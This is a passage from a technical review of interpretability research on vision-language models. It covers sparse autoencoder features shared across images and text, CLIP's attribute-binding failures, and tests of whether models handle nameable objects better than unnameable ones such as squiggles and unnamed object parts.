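Rewarding similar codes can also merge directions. In a simplified case with one concept, Lee and colleagues show that a strong enough reward replaces the image and text directions with their average. For the baseball pair, this would lose 21% of each direction's squared length. But merging becomes worthwhile only when the weight on the reward exceeds

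2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. For baseball, that is about 0.53, thousands of times the weight that Dhimoïla and colleagues used. The two papers don't scale their losses in exactly the same way, but such a small weight probably works mainly by choosing between dictionaries that reconstruct the data about equally well.

Lee and colleagues instead address the problem by training the two SAEs separately and then pairing features whose activations are correlated. When they used SAE codes from CLIP to search for captions, the correct caption ranked first for 16.0% of images with this method, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary shared SAE and 4.7% for a shared SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' term. The difference between the two shared SAEs is within the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues also added the term to a different type of SAE than Dhimoïla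 and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't fully test the latter's method.

They also prove that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, assuming that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts. Real captions leave things out, as Schrodi and colleagues stress in their work on information imbalance, so image details missing from the caption could produce a gap even if every shared concept had a single direction.

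### How much the training method explains

The three studies disagree about whether matching relies on pairs of single-modality features or on shared features, and about whether shared features reflect the model's own directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues provide the best evidence on the role of training. They trained several types of SAE on the same CLIP model, with the same dictionary size and a target of 20 active features. R² measures reconstruction quality, and the last column is the ratio of alignment explained by shared features to alignment explained by single-modality features.

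| Type of SAE | R² | Shared-to-single ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| TopK | 0.78 | 1.98 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Matching pursuit with the alignment term | 0.84 | 4.23 |

The first four types differ in how they decide which activations to set to zero. Matching pursuit picks the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

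Researchers studying the same VLM could therefore report that single-modality features explain three times as much alignment as shared ones, or less than a quarter as much. Papadimitriou and colleagues used BatchTopK, for which the two kinds of feature contribute about equally. Their energy-weighted scores make the dictionary look more divided than this, because the strongest features often mark modality.

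The type of SAE is only one influence on these results. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced the matching pursuit SAE, reports that this SAE helps reveal structure shared between a VLM's modalities. Yet on CLIP it had the lowest ratio in the table until Dhimoïla and colleagues added their term. The VLM matters too, since the same SAE without the term had a ratio of 8.7 on the larger OpenCLIP model. So does the mix of training data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied it from five images per text to five texts per image, the numbers of image and text features shifted with it, although the strongest features stayed much the same.

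Whether a concept has one direction for both images and text, or one for each, is harder to settle. Lee and colleagues measured distances between features from separately trained SAEs, so a shared dictionary can't have created those distances. But two SAEs trained on the same image vectors would also produce somewhat different directions. Comparing the distance between image and text features with the distance between features from two image-only SAEs would show how much of the 55 degrees comes from CLIP rather than from training separate SAEs.

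This dispute matters less for naming than it seems to, because all three studies find related image and text features for things like baseball and surfboards. They differ on how a model stores the relation.

### Bindings that CLIP loses when matching

A simpler case, without SAEs, shows how a model can represent the same information for both images and text and still fail to connect the two. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP often scores a caption about a blue square and an orange triangle higher than the correct one. Researchers call the link between an attribute and its object a binding. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) asked whether CLIP fails to encode bindings or fails to match them between images and text.

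Researchers tested CLIP on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. When CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 58% of the time on the test scenes, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then trained linear probes separately on the vectors from CLIP's image encoder and text encoder. One probe, for example, had to identify the cube's colour from eight options. The probes were correct for 96% of test images and nearly all test captions, compared with 12% for guessing.

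These figures overstate the evidence a little. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to report which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. A second experiment gives better support. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where only its combination of colour and shape was unusual. The classifier stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects, while matching images to captions remained at chance. The colour probes on images did lose accuracy in crowded scenes, falling from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

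The researchers then left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix A to transform the text vectors before matching:

score = image vector · (A × text vector)

The training data included captions with swapped attributes, so the matrix had to learn to distinguish them from the correct captions. Accuracy on the CLEVR choice rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix can rearrange the information in a text vector but cannot add the contents of a particular scene, so the text encoder must already have represented which object had which colour. The change also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

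Both encoders represent the plain English description "orange square and blue triangle", but a labelling method based on cosine similarity would still struggle to choose it over "blue square and orange triangle". When such a method finds no good label for a feature, researchers should therefore try a learned map between the two encoders' representations before they conclude that there are no words for the feature.

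### Image-only features can have names

An image-only feature can have an ordinary name, and a shared feature can get the wrong one. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, provide examples of both problems. They study the individual coordinates of CLIP's output vectors, and calculate how much of each coordinate's size comes from the image in 10,000 or more image-caption pairs:

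R = average of |image value| / (|image value| + |text value|)

A coordinate counts as image-dominant if its R is more than one standard deviation above the average for all coordinates. One image-dominant coordinate responded to repeated patterns and another to watery blue scenes. Both are easy to describe, and both also responded to related text, the first to a phrase about tufted upholstery and the second to mentions of snow and winter.

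The cutoff is relative, so a model will usually have some image-dominant coordinates even if text also activates them strongly. The evidence that these coordinates hold specifically visual information is modest. When Yan and colleagues removed 426 of them, image classification accuracy fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% when 426 random coordinates were removed.

One text-dominant coordinate shows how a label can mislead. The captions that activated it most were about couples cuddling and hugging, but most of the images that activated it contained a lot of red. Someone who saw only the images would probably label it "red", while someone who saw only the captions might choose "affection". Either label alone would hide the mismatch between the captions and the images. The two properties could be connected, since romantic pictures often contain red, or the coordinate could mix unrelated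 properties.

Whether a feature responds to text doesn't establish whether people can name it, because the response depends on the SAE, the activation cutoff, and what the captions happen to mention. Researchers looking for features that might lack names could start with those that respond only to images, but they would still have to test whether people can describe them. They could also miss unnamed distinctions within features that respond to both images and text.

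### Dictionaries that change between runs

Researchers need to know whether a feature belongs to the model before they ask why it has no name. SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs, a popular type, were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

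The same problem affects VLMs. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2 and matched the features of each pair of runs as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched directions was 0.16. It rose to 0.92 when they kept only the 512 features with the most energy in each run, which account for about 99% of the total energy. The runs therefore differ mainly in their rarely used features.

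Rare features can still have meanings that are easy to name. Papadimitriou and colleagues found rare features for yaks and for Valentine's Day hearts. But representing such a rare concept improves an SAE's overall reconstruction so little that the next training run may use the feature for something else.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest another reason for the instability. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Features that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance, while unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. But the unstable features of different runs tended to lie in the same subspaces, which are smaller regions of the activation space. The runs therefore seem to learn different directions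 within the same region.

This can combine nameable properties into a feature that nobody can name. Suppose a model represents "striped" as (1, 0) and "blue" as (0, 1). One SAE might learn these two directions. Another might learn (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It can reconstruct a vector that is only striped by adding 0.71 times each of the first two directions, and it needs only one feature for a vector that is equally striped and blue. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data, and the second may even be sparser if stripes and blue usually occur together. But its second feature increases with stripes and decreases with blue, so people might struggle to name it from its top images. The difficulty would come from the choice of directions, since "striped" and "blue" are enough to describe every vector in this example.

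The type of SAE also influences this choice. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows this for the overlap between features that fire together.

A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature is real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal SAEs with versions in which an important part stays at or near its random starting values while the rest learns. Some of these versions matched fully trained SAEs at reconstructing activations, and their features got similar interpretability scores. Some features had specific labels, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The parts that could learn still adapted to the data, but the result shows that a sensible label can fit a feature whose direction the SAE hardly learned. These experiments used text, so finding out how far the problem extends to images would require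 similar controls on VLMs.

A researcher who finds a VLM feature that nobody can name should therefore retrain the SAE with several seeds. If the feature keeps reappearing, it is less likely to be an accident of training. If only its region reappears, other directions in that region may be easier to name. If neither reappears, the feature may be an artefact, or it may be real but rare, like the yaks. Fine visual distinctions that people have never needed to name are probably often rare too, so they would fall in the part of the dictionary that SAEs recover least reliably.

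## Tests with nameable and unnameable objects

Dictionary studies start with a model's features and look for words that fit them. Researchers can also start with objects, some with ordinary names and some without, and compare how well a VLM handles each kind. The most detailed tests ask the model to match objects instead of describing them, so it can be right without finding a word for them.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

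A VLM can fail a matching test because its image encoder missed the relevant detail or because its language model didn't use it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by testing image encoders alone and then inside VLMs. It used VLMs whose training had adjusted only the connector between the encoder and the language model, so each encoder was the same in both tests.

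In one task, two photographs showed the same scene in different light or from different angles. The first had one marked point and the second had four lettered points, and the VLM had to give the letter of the matching point. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the lettered points, and took the most similar as its answer. The table gives the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of the six tasks. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

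| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in the same scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match a part across similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| Match an art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |

On most tasks, the VLM did about as well without the picture as with it. It also chose the answer letters in similar proportions either way, which suggests that its choices often came from the language model's biases.

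Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost by repeating the vector comparison after the connector and at successive layers of the language model. The comparison generally kept working, though its performance sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little, so the wording of the question was not the main problem. Finally, they trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model brought the largest improvement on most tasks. They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. *Seeing but Not Believing* supports this with a study of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of its input. Deeper layers often attended to the relevant part of the image even when the answer was wrong,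 although a model can attend to a region without extracting the right detail from it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLM. Fu and colleagues gave the encoder test the locations of the points and the rule for comparing them, while the VLM had to find the letters in the picture and work out what the question meant. For the distance task, they also trained an extra network to read depth from the encoder's activations. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difficulty of following the instructions.

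Missing words can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears when the question uses only everyday English. On "Which object is closer to the camera?", the VLM scored 23 points below the encoder.

### Object parts with and without names

Shahgir and colleagues think names explain much of what vision-language models (VLMs) distinguish internally. They say that a VLM that can name two things compares the names instead of the pictures. When it has no names for them, it compares rough descriptions, which are often wrong.

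They tested this on SPair-71k, a collection of photographs in which the same points are marked on every object of a given kind. They sorted the points by hand into well-known parts, such as a bicycle's pedal, and places without an established name, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. This produced 11,362 questions about named points and 11,792 about unnamed ones. As in Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, the model had to choose among four lettered points in a second picture, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

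Shahgir and colleagues obtained answers in three ways. For a direct answer, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that it would produce a letter next. For a step-by-step answer, they asked the model to reason in writing first. They also used a representation probe, which compared the activations for a small square around each point and picked the most similar option. They ran the probe at every layer of the language model and reported the result from the best layer.

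For Qwen3VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the accuracies were:

| Points | Direct | Step by step | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |

The model's best text accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher on named points than on unnamed ones (65.3% vs. 47.9%). But the probe's accuracy was also 7.0 percentage points higher on named points (68.6% vs. 61.6%), so the unnamed points may be harder to tell apart in the activations. The gap in text accuracy was still 10.4 percentage points larger than the gap in probe accuracy.

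Each group has more than 11,000 questions, so chance would account for only about 2 of those points if the questions were independent. The uncertainty is larger than that because many questions share photographs and points.

The subtraction also treats a percentage point of probe accuracy as equivalent to a percentage point of text accuracy. Dividing the text answers' lead over guessing by the probe's lead avoids this assumption. For named points, the text answers were 40.3 percentage points above guessing and the probe was 43.6 above, so the text answers achieved 92% of the probe's lead. For unnamed points, they achieved 63% (22.9 of 36.6). Both calculations lead to the conclusion that this model makes better use of its activations when the part has a name.

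The written reasoning fits this account. When asked about an aircraft, the smallest Qwen model identified the marked point as the nose cone, labelled each option with a part name, and chose the option it had also labelled "nose cone". Writing out the steps raised Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points on named parts and 7.6 on unnamed ones.

### Squiggles and strangers' faces

The parts of a photograph differ in more than their names, since some are small, blurred or hidden behind others. Shahgir and colleagues therefore drew their own pictures, which contained either ten common shapes, such as squares, circles and stars, or random squiggles. A program made each squiggle by choosing random points and fitting a smooth curve through them. The model had to match a shape in one picture to the same shape among four in a second picture.

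Qwen3VL-8B matched the common shapes almost perfectly. On the squiggles, its direct answers were right 57.1% of the time, while the probe reached 86.1%. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the accuracy of its answers to 37.7%. In one transcript, the 2-billion-parameter version described the reference squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" top, wrote that only one of the options had the same roof, and chose that option. Shahgir and colleagues regard such descriptions as hallucinations that mislead the model.

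Reasoning lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points for Qwen3VL-8B and 8.4 for the 4-billion-parameter version, but changed it by less than 3 points in either direction for the other six models tested. Most of those six already scored close to chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. Reasoning helped with unnamed points in photographs, where a rough description such as "near the back of the saddle" may be enough. *VLM2-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for matching visual cues, also found no simple rule for when reasoning in language helps and when it introduces bias, and recommends working this out.

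The experiment with faces compared celebrities with computer-generated strangers. Shahgir and colleagues gave an image generator one picture of each person and asked for four new ones with different poses, lighting, clothes and hairstyles. They used the same generator for both groups so that its visual quirks wouldn't reveal which group a face belonged to. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models couldn't match people by sex or ethnicity. A celebrity counted as known to a model if it named him correctly in at least one of the four pictures. The researchers left out the InternVL3.5 models because they recognised too few celebrities. Each of the remaining models knew between 8 and 11.

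We can apply the same subtraction to every model and experiment. Each figure below is the drop in best text accuracy from nameable to unnameable items, minus the drop in probe accuracy. A positive number means that text accuracy dropped more than probe accuracy.

| Model | Object parts | Shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 6.7 | 42.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 9.9 | 42.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 10.4 | 28.9 | 0.8 |
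| InternVL3.5-2B | −5.4 | 34.0 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.7 | 59.2 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 4.3 | 59.2 | not tested |
| Gemma3-4B | −3.9 | 31.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.6 | 39.7 | 4.2 |

The effect is very large for shapes and much smaller for everything else. Two models show the opposite effect on object parts. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness at the task, since both scored low even on named parts.

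The faces are the least convincing case. Qwen3VL-8B's best text accuracy was 19.5 points higher for celebrities than for strangers, but the probe's accuracy was also 18.7 points higher, a difference of less than one point. Celebrities may have been easier to match in the activations because the image generator had also learned what they look like, and so drew them more consistently than people it had only one picture of.

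Shahgir and colleagues also showed the model a painting and asked it to find another in the same style. They divided the paintings by whether the model could name the painter. Qwen3VL-8B's accuracy was 73.0% when it could name the painters and 47.8% when it couldn't. The probe's accuracies were 68.2% and 51.2%. But two paintings counted as having the same style if the same person painted them, so a model that could name the painters could find the match by name. Gemma3-4B again showed the opposite pattern, doing slightly better with painters it couldn't name.

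### Words inside the model

If a VLM compares names, some trace of those names should appear in its activations. Shahgir and colleagues looked for such traces with the logit lens, taking the top token at each image patch in each layer.

When Gemma3-12B was shown a star, the top tokens were unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30. Over the next few layers they included "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed", and around layer 34 the top token became "star". In later layers it was "five", presumably for the number of points. A photograph of the singer Jungkook produced his name and then "BTS", his band. A patch of a squiggle produced "legs".

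To compare whole sets of objects, they calculated how much the tokens for two objects in a picture overlap:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (number of tokens shared by A and B) / (number of different tokens in A and B together)

Suppose the patches of a star give "star", "five" and "red", and those of a circle give "circle", "round" and "red". They share one of five different tokens, so the distance is 0.8. If one squiggle gives "legs", "line" and "red", and another gives "legs", "line" and "black", they share two of four, so the distance is 0.5. From layer 4 onwards in both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3VL-8B, the average distance was higher between common shapes than between squiggles, and higher between celebrities than between strangers.

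This measure shows whether the tokens differ but not whether they describe anything. If the second squiggle's tokens had been "and", "in" and "from", its distance from the first would have been 1, the maximum. In Gemma3-12B, the difference between common shapes and squiggles began long before layer 30, in layers where the tokens had nothing to do with the pictures, so it can't have come from names there. It may only mean that common shapes have more distinct activations, as the probe had already shown.

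The later layers are better evidence, because "star" is the name of the shape. The lens results are consistent with a model that compares names, but a model could also represent the name and match the shapes in some other way. Shahgir and colleagues didn't test this by removing the name from the activations and checking whether matching got worse. The word "legs" also doesn't show that the model had no better description of the squiggle. LatentLens often finds words where the logit lens fails, but nobody seems to have tried it on these squiggles.

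### Is the missing name responsible?

The named objects are also easier to tell apart than the unnamed ones. Stars and circles look very different, while squiggles look similar to one another. The probe was perfect or nearly perfect on common shapes for most models but scored between 74% and 92% on squiggles, so squiggles were harder even without words involved. Subtracting the probe's difference corrects for this only roughly, because a model might handle easy comparisons well and hard ones badly whether or not the objects had names.

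Familiarity is harder still to separate from naming. A VLM has seen many stars, most of them near the word "star", but has never seen a particular random squiggle. It could do better on stars because it has a word for them or because it has seen their shape so often. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) shows that familiarity can inflate scores. It tested VLMs on classic visual illusions and then altered the pictures so that the right answer changed. Many models kept giving the old answer, so their high scores on the originals partly reflected memory.

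To separate the effect of names from the effects of complexity and familiarity, researchers could test simple shapes that have no name, intricate shapes that do, and unnamed shapes that appear often in the training data. Shahgir and colleagues instead taught models invented names for the squiggles, which improved matching even though the shapes stayed the same.

The division of the object parts is also weak because Shahgir and colleagues relied on their own judgment of which parts are well known, rather than on whether speakers agree on what to call them. One of their unnamed points lies on the rear window of a car, and Qwen3VL-2B described it as the top of the rear window. The model then gave the same description to two of the four options, although one of them was at the bottom of the window, and it chose the wrong one. English has no single word for either place, but "top of the rear window"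 and "bottom of the rear window" distinguish them, so the model had suitable words and applied them to the wrong point.

If many of the unnamed points are like this one, the 10.4-point difference partly measures how badly the model handles short phrases about position. Researchers could measure how nameable each point is by asking a group of people to label it and recording how often they agree, then compare the results with the model's accuracy.

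A model may also not have learned a name that exists in English. Shahgir and colleagues checked this for faces and painters but sorted the object parts once for all models. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a stricter check. They ask the model whether the picture shows a given thing, such as a pale tussock moth, and repeat the question with three wrong names. They count the thing as recognised only if the model answers yes to the right name and no to the others. They then tested models on factual questions about landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals. Some wrong answers came from failing this check, but others came after passing it. In some of the latter cases, the model answered correctly once the question contained the name.

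No one seems to have independently replicated the comparison between named and unnamed items yet. The evidence comes from one group's experiments on eight open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Other researchers have reported the broader gap between activations and answers, including Fu and colleagues, who found it in three widely used VLMs.

### What a wrong letter shows

In all these experiments, the model answers with a letter and never has to produce a description that someone else could use. Neither a correct nor an incorrect answer shows whether the model can describe the squiggle.

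When the language model chooses the wrong letter but a probe gets the right answer, the model has failed to use a distinction present in its activations. This doesn't show that words can't describe the distinction. An observer with the same two pictures might describe it easily, as with the car window. For a squiggle, the observer could say that it crosses itself twice near the left edge, which might be enough to pick it out from four.

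The probe shows that two patches have similar activations, but it doesn't identify the property that makes them similar. The match could be based on the curve of the line, its thickness or how crowded the region is. To label the feature responsible, someone would still have to find it and test descriptions of it.

The results matter more for labelling methods that ask a VLM to explain its own features. A model that describes a squiggle as a tangle with a roof may describe a feature that responds to squiggles in the same way. The bad description would then come from the strategy that Shahgir and colleagues describe, and a person or another model might describe the feature better from the same images.

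### Perception tests on newer models

Newer and much larger models have produced different results on related tests. *BabyVision* (2026) contains 388 questions on things that young children can do with little or no language, such as spotting small differences, following a line and completing a visual pattern. It also has a version in which models answer with an image, because many of the tasks are easier to solve by drawing than by describing. *BabyVision* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the original tests, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. Other leading models at the time did worse, with GPT-5.2 scoring 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

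A large part of the failure behind these scores came from how the images reached the models, rather than from missing words. *ResVision* (2026) changes how images are resized and lets a model inspect details without losing their surroundings, but it does not give the model names for the shapes. Averaged over four models, accuracy on BabyVision's 163 questions about fine differences rose from 42.3% to 78.1%. The gain on following lines was smaller, from 40.0% to 50.7%.

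Poor image handling is a weaker explanation for Shahgir and colleagues' results with squiggles. Their probe matched most of the squiggles using activations from the same pictures at the same resolution, so the detail had survived. Closer inspection might still help a language model use detail it already has, but nobody can tell without adding that step to the squiggle test.

Frontier models now do well on many comparisons of this kind. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models and found them all strong at distinguishing similar things and at matching. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 surpassed the average young adult in July 2026 at distinguishing real portraits from generated ones. People often find it hard to say what makes a face look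 generated. The result suggests that a model can use subtle cues to classify portraits, but the labels "real" and "generated" are ordinary words, and the cues may have names too.

Other benchmarks still find large weaknesses, many of them in perceiving things that are easy to name. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces *PerceptionBench* results in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on fine-grained recognition and 67.0% on comparison. It scored 55.5% on depth, although "nearer" and "farther" are among the first words that children learn. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, but counting remained the hardest, with no model above 27.5%. Before Astra was added, all eight models failed 61.8% of the counting questions in every run. The same was true of 24.6% of the questions on recognising contours, the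 ability closest to matching squiggles. If missing words were the main obstacle, counting should have been easier than recognising contours.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports an even wider gap between models and people. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of its 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. The tasks include scanning a whole picture to count connected regions and following a path step by step. "Region" and "path" are common words, and the difficulty seems to come from having to look repeatedly. The test has only five problems of each type and predates GPT-6 Astra.

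These benchmarks sort their questions by ability, not by whether the objects have names, so none confirms or refutes the effect that Shahgir and colleagues found. Anyone with access to a frontier model could give it the same object parts and squiggles and compare its text answers. But the probe requires the model's activations, which companies with closed models don't usually share. Without the probe, an outside researcher could measure the equivalent of the 17.4-point difference but not of the 7.0 points to subtract from it.

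## Comparing verbal and pictorial explanations

In the matching tests, the models answered with letters, so the results don't show whether words could have described the shapes. A more direct test would explain the same feature once in words and once in pictures, then check which explanation helps more with new images. If pictures help much more than the best available description, that description may leave something out.

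### The prediction test

One way to test an explanation of a feature is to give it to a judge with two new images and ask which image activates the feature more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports an early version of this test with human judges and an older type of image network. Judges were right 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs that strongly activate a unit, and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images designed to show what the unit detects.

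People can sometimes pass such a test without understanding the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a trial in which the weakly activating examples make it obvious that a neuron doesn't detect corn. This is enough to choose the right image, although it is hard to say what pattern the neuron does respond to. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones. If the test measures only how well people understand the feature, accuracy should fall to 50% under this control.

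Gu and colleagues make this shortcut harder by pairing images that the encoder represents similarly. The two images in each pair are more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the feature strongly and the other activates it less than 15% as much. The images come from two bird collections (CUB and NABirds, which covers North America), a collection of cars, and ImageNet. For each collection, they tested 1,000 SAE features from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone, and 1,000 from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images paired with text, using five pairs per feature. The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model.

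### Turning a changed feature back into a picture

Gu and colleagues also show the judge how a photograph changes when they turn the feature down or up. They first change the vectors of the patches where the feature is most active:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd

Here h is a patch's vector, z is the feature's activation there, d is the feature's direction, and γ is the factor that scales the activation. If z is 2, setting γ to 0 subtracts 2d and removes the feature, while setting γ to 4 adds 6d. The formula changes the original vector rather than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, which would introduce the SAE's other errors. The changed vectors then pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate decoder network turns the output into an image.

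In one example, the strongly and weakly activating images suggested that a feature was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have responded to the tail's pose or prominence, or to birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the activation, the tail turned bright white, suggesting that the feature responded to colour.

The reconstructions are imperfect evidence. When Gu and colleagues ran them back through the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random changes. The visible change may therefore not always come from the feature.

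The decoder needs patch vectors, so it can't directly show features of the single vector that summarises a whole image. Instead, Gu and colleagues find the active patch features that most influence an image-level feature and change them together. This moved the image-level feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time. In one case, a bird's neck changed from brown to grey with black spots. The effect levelled off only once they changed about 128 patch features, some of which tracked an object's presence, colour or shape. An image-level feature may therefore lack a short name because it combines many properties, even if each is easy to describe.

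### Words against pictures

The table shows the judge's percentage of correct choices for DINOv3's features. GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the sentences, based on the strongly activating images.

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongly activating images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
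| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All of these pictures | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both explanations come from the same images. Sentences beat guessing by 98% as much as pictures did on ImageNet, 79% on NABirds, 66% on cars and 63% on CUB. Each score is based on 5,000 pairs, so chance could produce a difference of about 2 points between two independent results. The ImageNet scores are therefore effectively tied, while the gaps of 3.5 to 5.9 points on birds and cars are probably real.

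The richest set of pictures beat the sentences by 12 points on NABirds, but it also contained more evidence. Most of the improvement came from the weakly activating images, which raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of image gave another 1.8 points on NABirds and improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of collection and encoder. On ImageNet, however, adding reconstructions to the strongly activating images without the weakly activating ones lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

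Gu and colleagues also tried two common automatic scores. One uses CLIP to measure how well a description matches the images, and the other measures how well it locates the active region. Both hardly changed when the description's writer received more evidence. They conclude that these scores aren't sensitive enough to judge descriptions of fine detail.

### Is missing vocabulary the cause?

Sentences and pictures both work less well on birds and cars than on ImageNet. Between ImageNet and cars, accuracy fell by 12.6 points for sentences and by 7.3 for strongly activating images, so more than half of the drop also occurs when the explanation contains no words. The gap between sentences and images is still wider on birds and cars, as one would expect if the encoder makes fine distinctions that English has no words for.

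The published examples also seem possible to describe in words. They include a white tail, taller and brighter headlights, and a white strip on a duck's face. The tail feature was unclear because the images fit several interpretations, but ordinary words were enough once the reconstruction showed which one was right. However, examples that readers can follow on the page are probably easier to describe than most, so they can't show how many features are hard to put into words.

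In a smaller experiment, the writer of the sentences received the same evidence that the judge received as pictures. The experiment covered 200 DINOv3 features from NABirds, with 1,000 pairs.

| Evidence | As one sentence | As pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Strongly activating images and reconstructions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
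| All of these | 67.1 | 72.9 |

A sentence based on all the evidence did better than the strongly activating pictures. The best pictures scored 10 points higher than the worst sentence. Giving the writer better evidence closes 4.2 points of that gap, and the other 5.8 points are the advantage of pictures when the writer has also seen all the evidence. This is the only gap in the table clearly larger than the roughly 4 points that chance could produce with 1,000 pairs.

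Even this gap need not come from vocabulary. Gu and colleagues required exactly one concise sentence, which they suggest could not hold all the information, so a paragraph might do better. The scores also depend on details of the experiment. In another test on 200 NABirds features from the same encoder, strongly activating pictures scored 70.6% instead of 63.4%. Outlining the active regions instead of colouring them lowered that score to 67.0%. Changing the format of the text might affect the scores as much.

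The writer may also have missed what the images had in common. *BrainExplore* (2025), which describes what activates patterns in human brain scans, reports that vision-language models shown several images often suggested a common property that was wrong or too general. It instead captioned each image separately and had a language model propose 3 to 12 hypotheses. *BrainExplore* used older models than GPT-5.6-Terra, but a single sentence from one model is still a weak test of what words can explain.

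Using a model as judge could bias the comparison in either direction. Shahgir and colleagues found that VLMs compare nameable things better than unnameable ones. A VLM judge might therefore make poor use of pictures of an unnameable feature, which would hide some of the pictures' advantage. But it could also choose the image that generally looks more like the example pictures, without identifying the feature. This would favor pictures, because a judge given a sentence has less opportunity to match by general resemblance.

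Some evidence suggests that models can stand in for human judges, but it comes from text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) asked people and language models to pick out the example that doesn't activate a feature. The human and model scores for the features had a correlation of 0.84. The human scores had a lower correlation, 0.50, with a measure of how well a written explanation identifies activating text. This may be because some patterns that people can recognise from examples are hard to explain in writing, or because the automatic explanations were poor.

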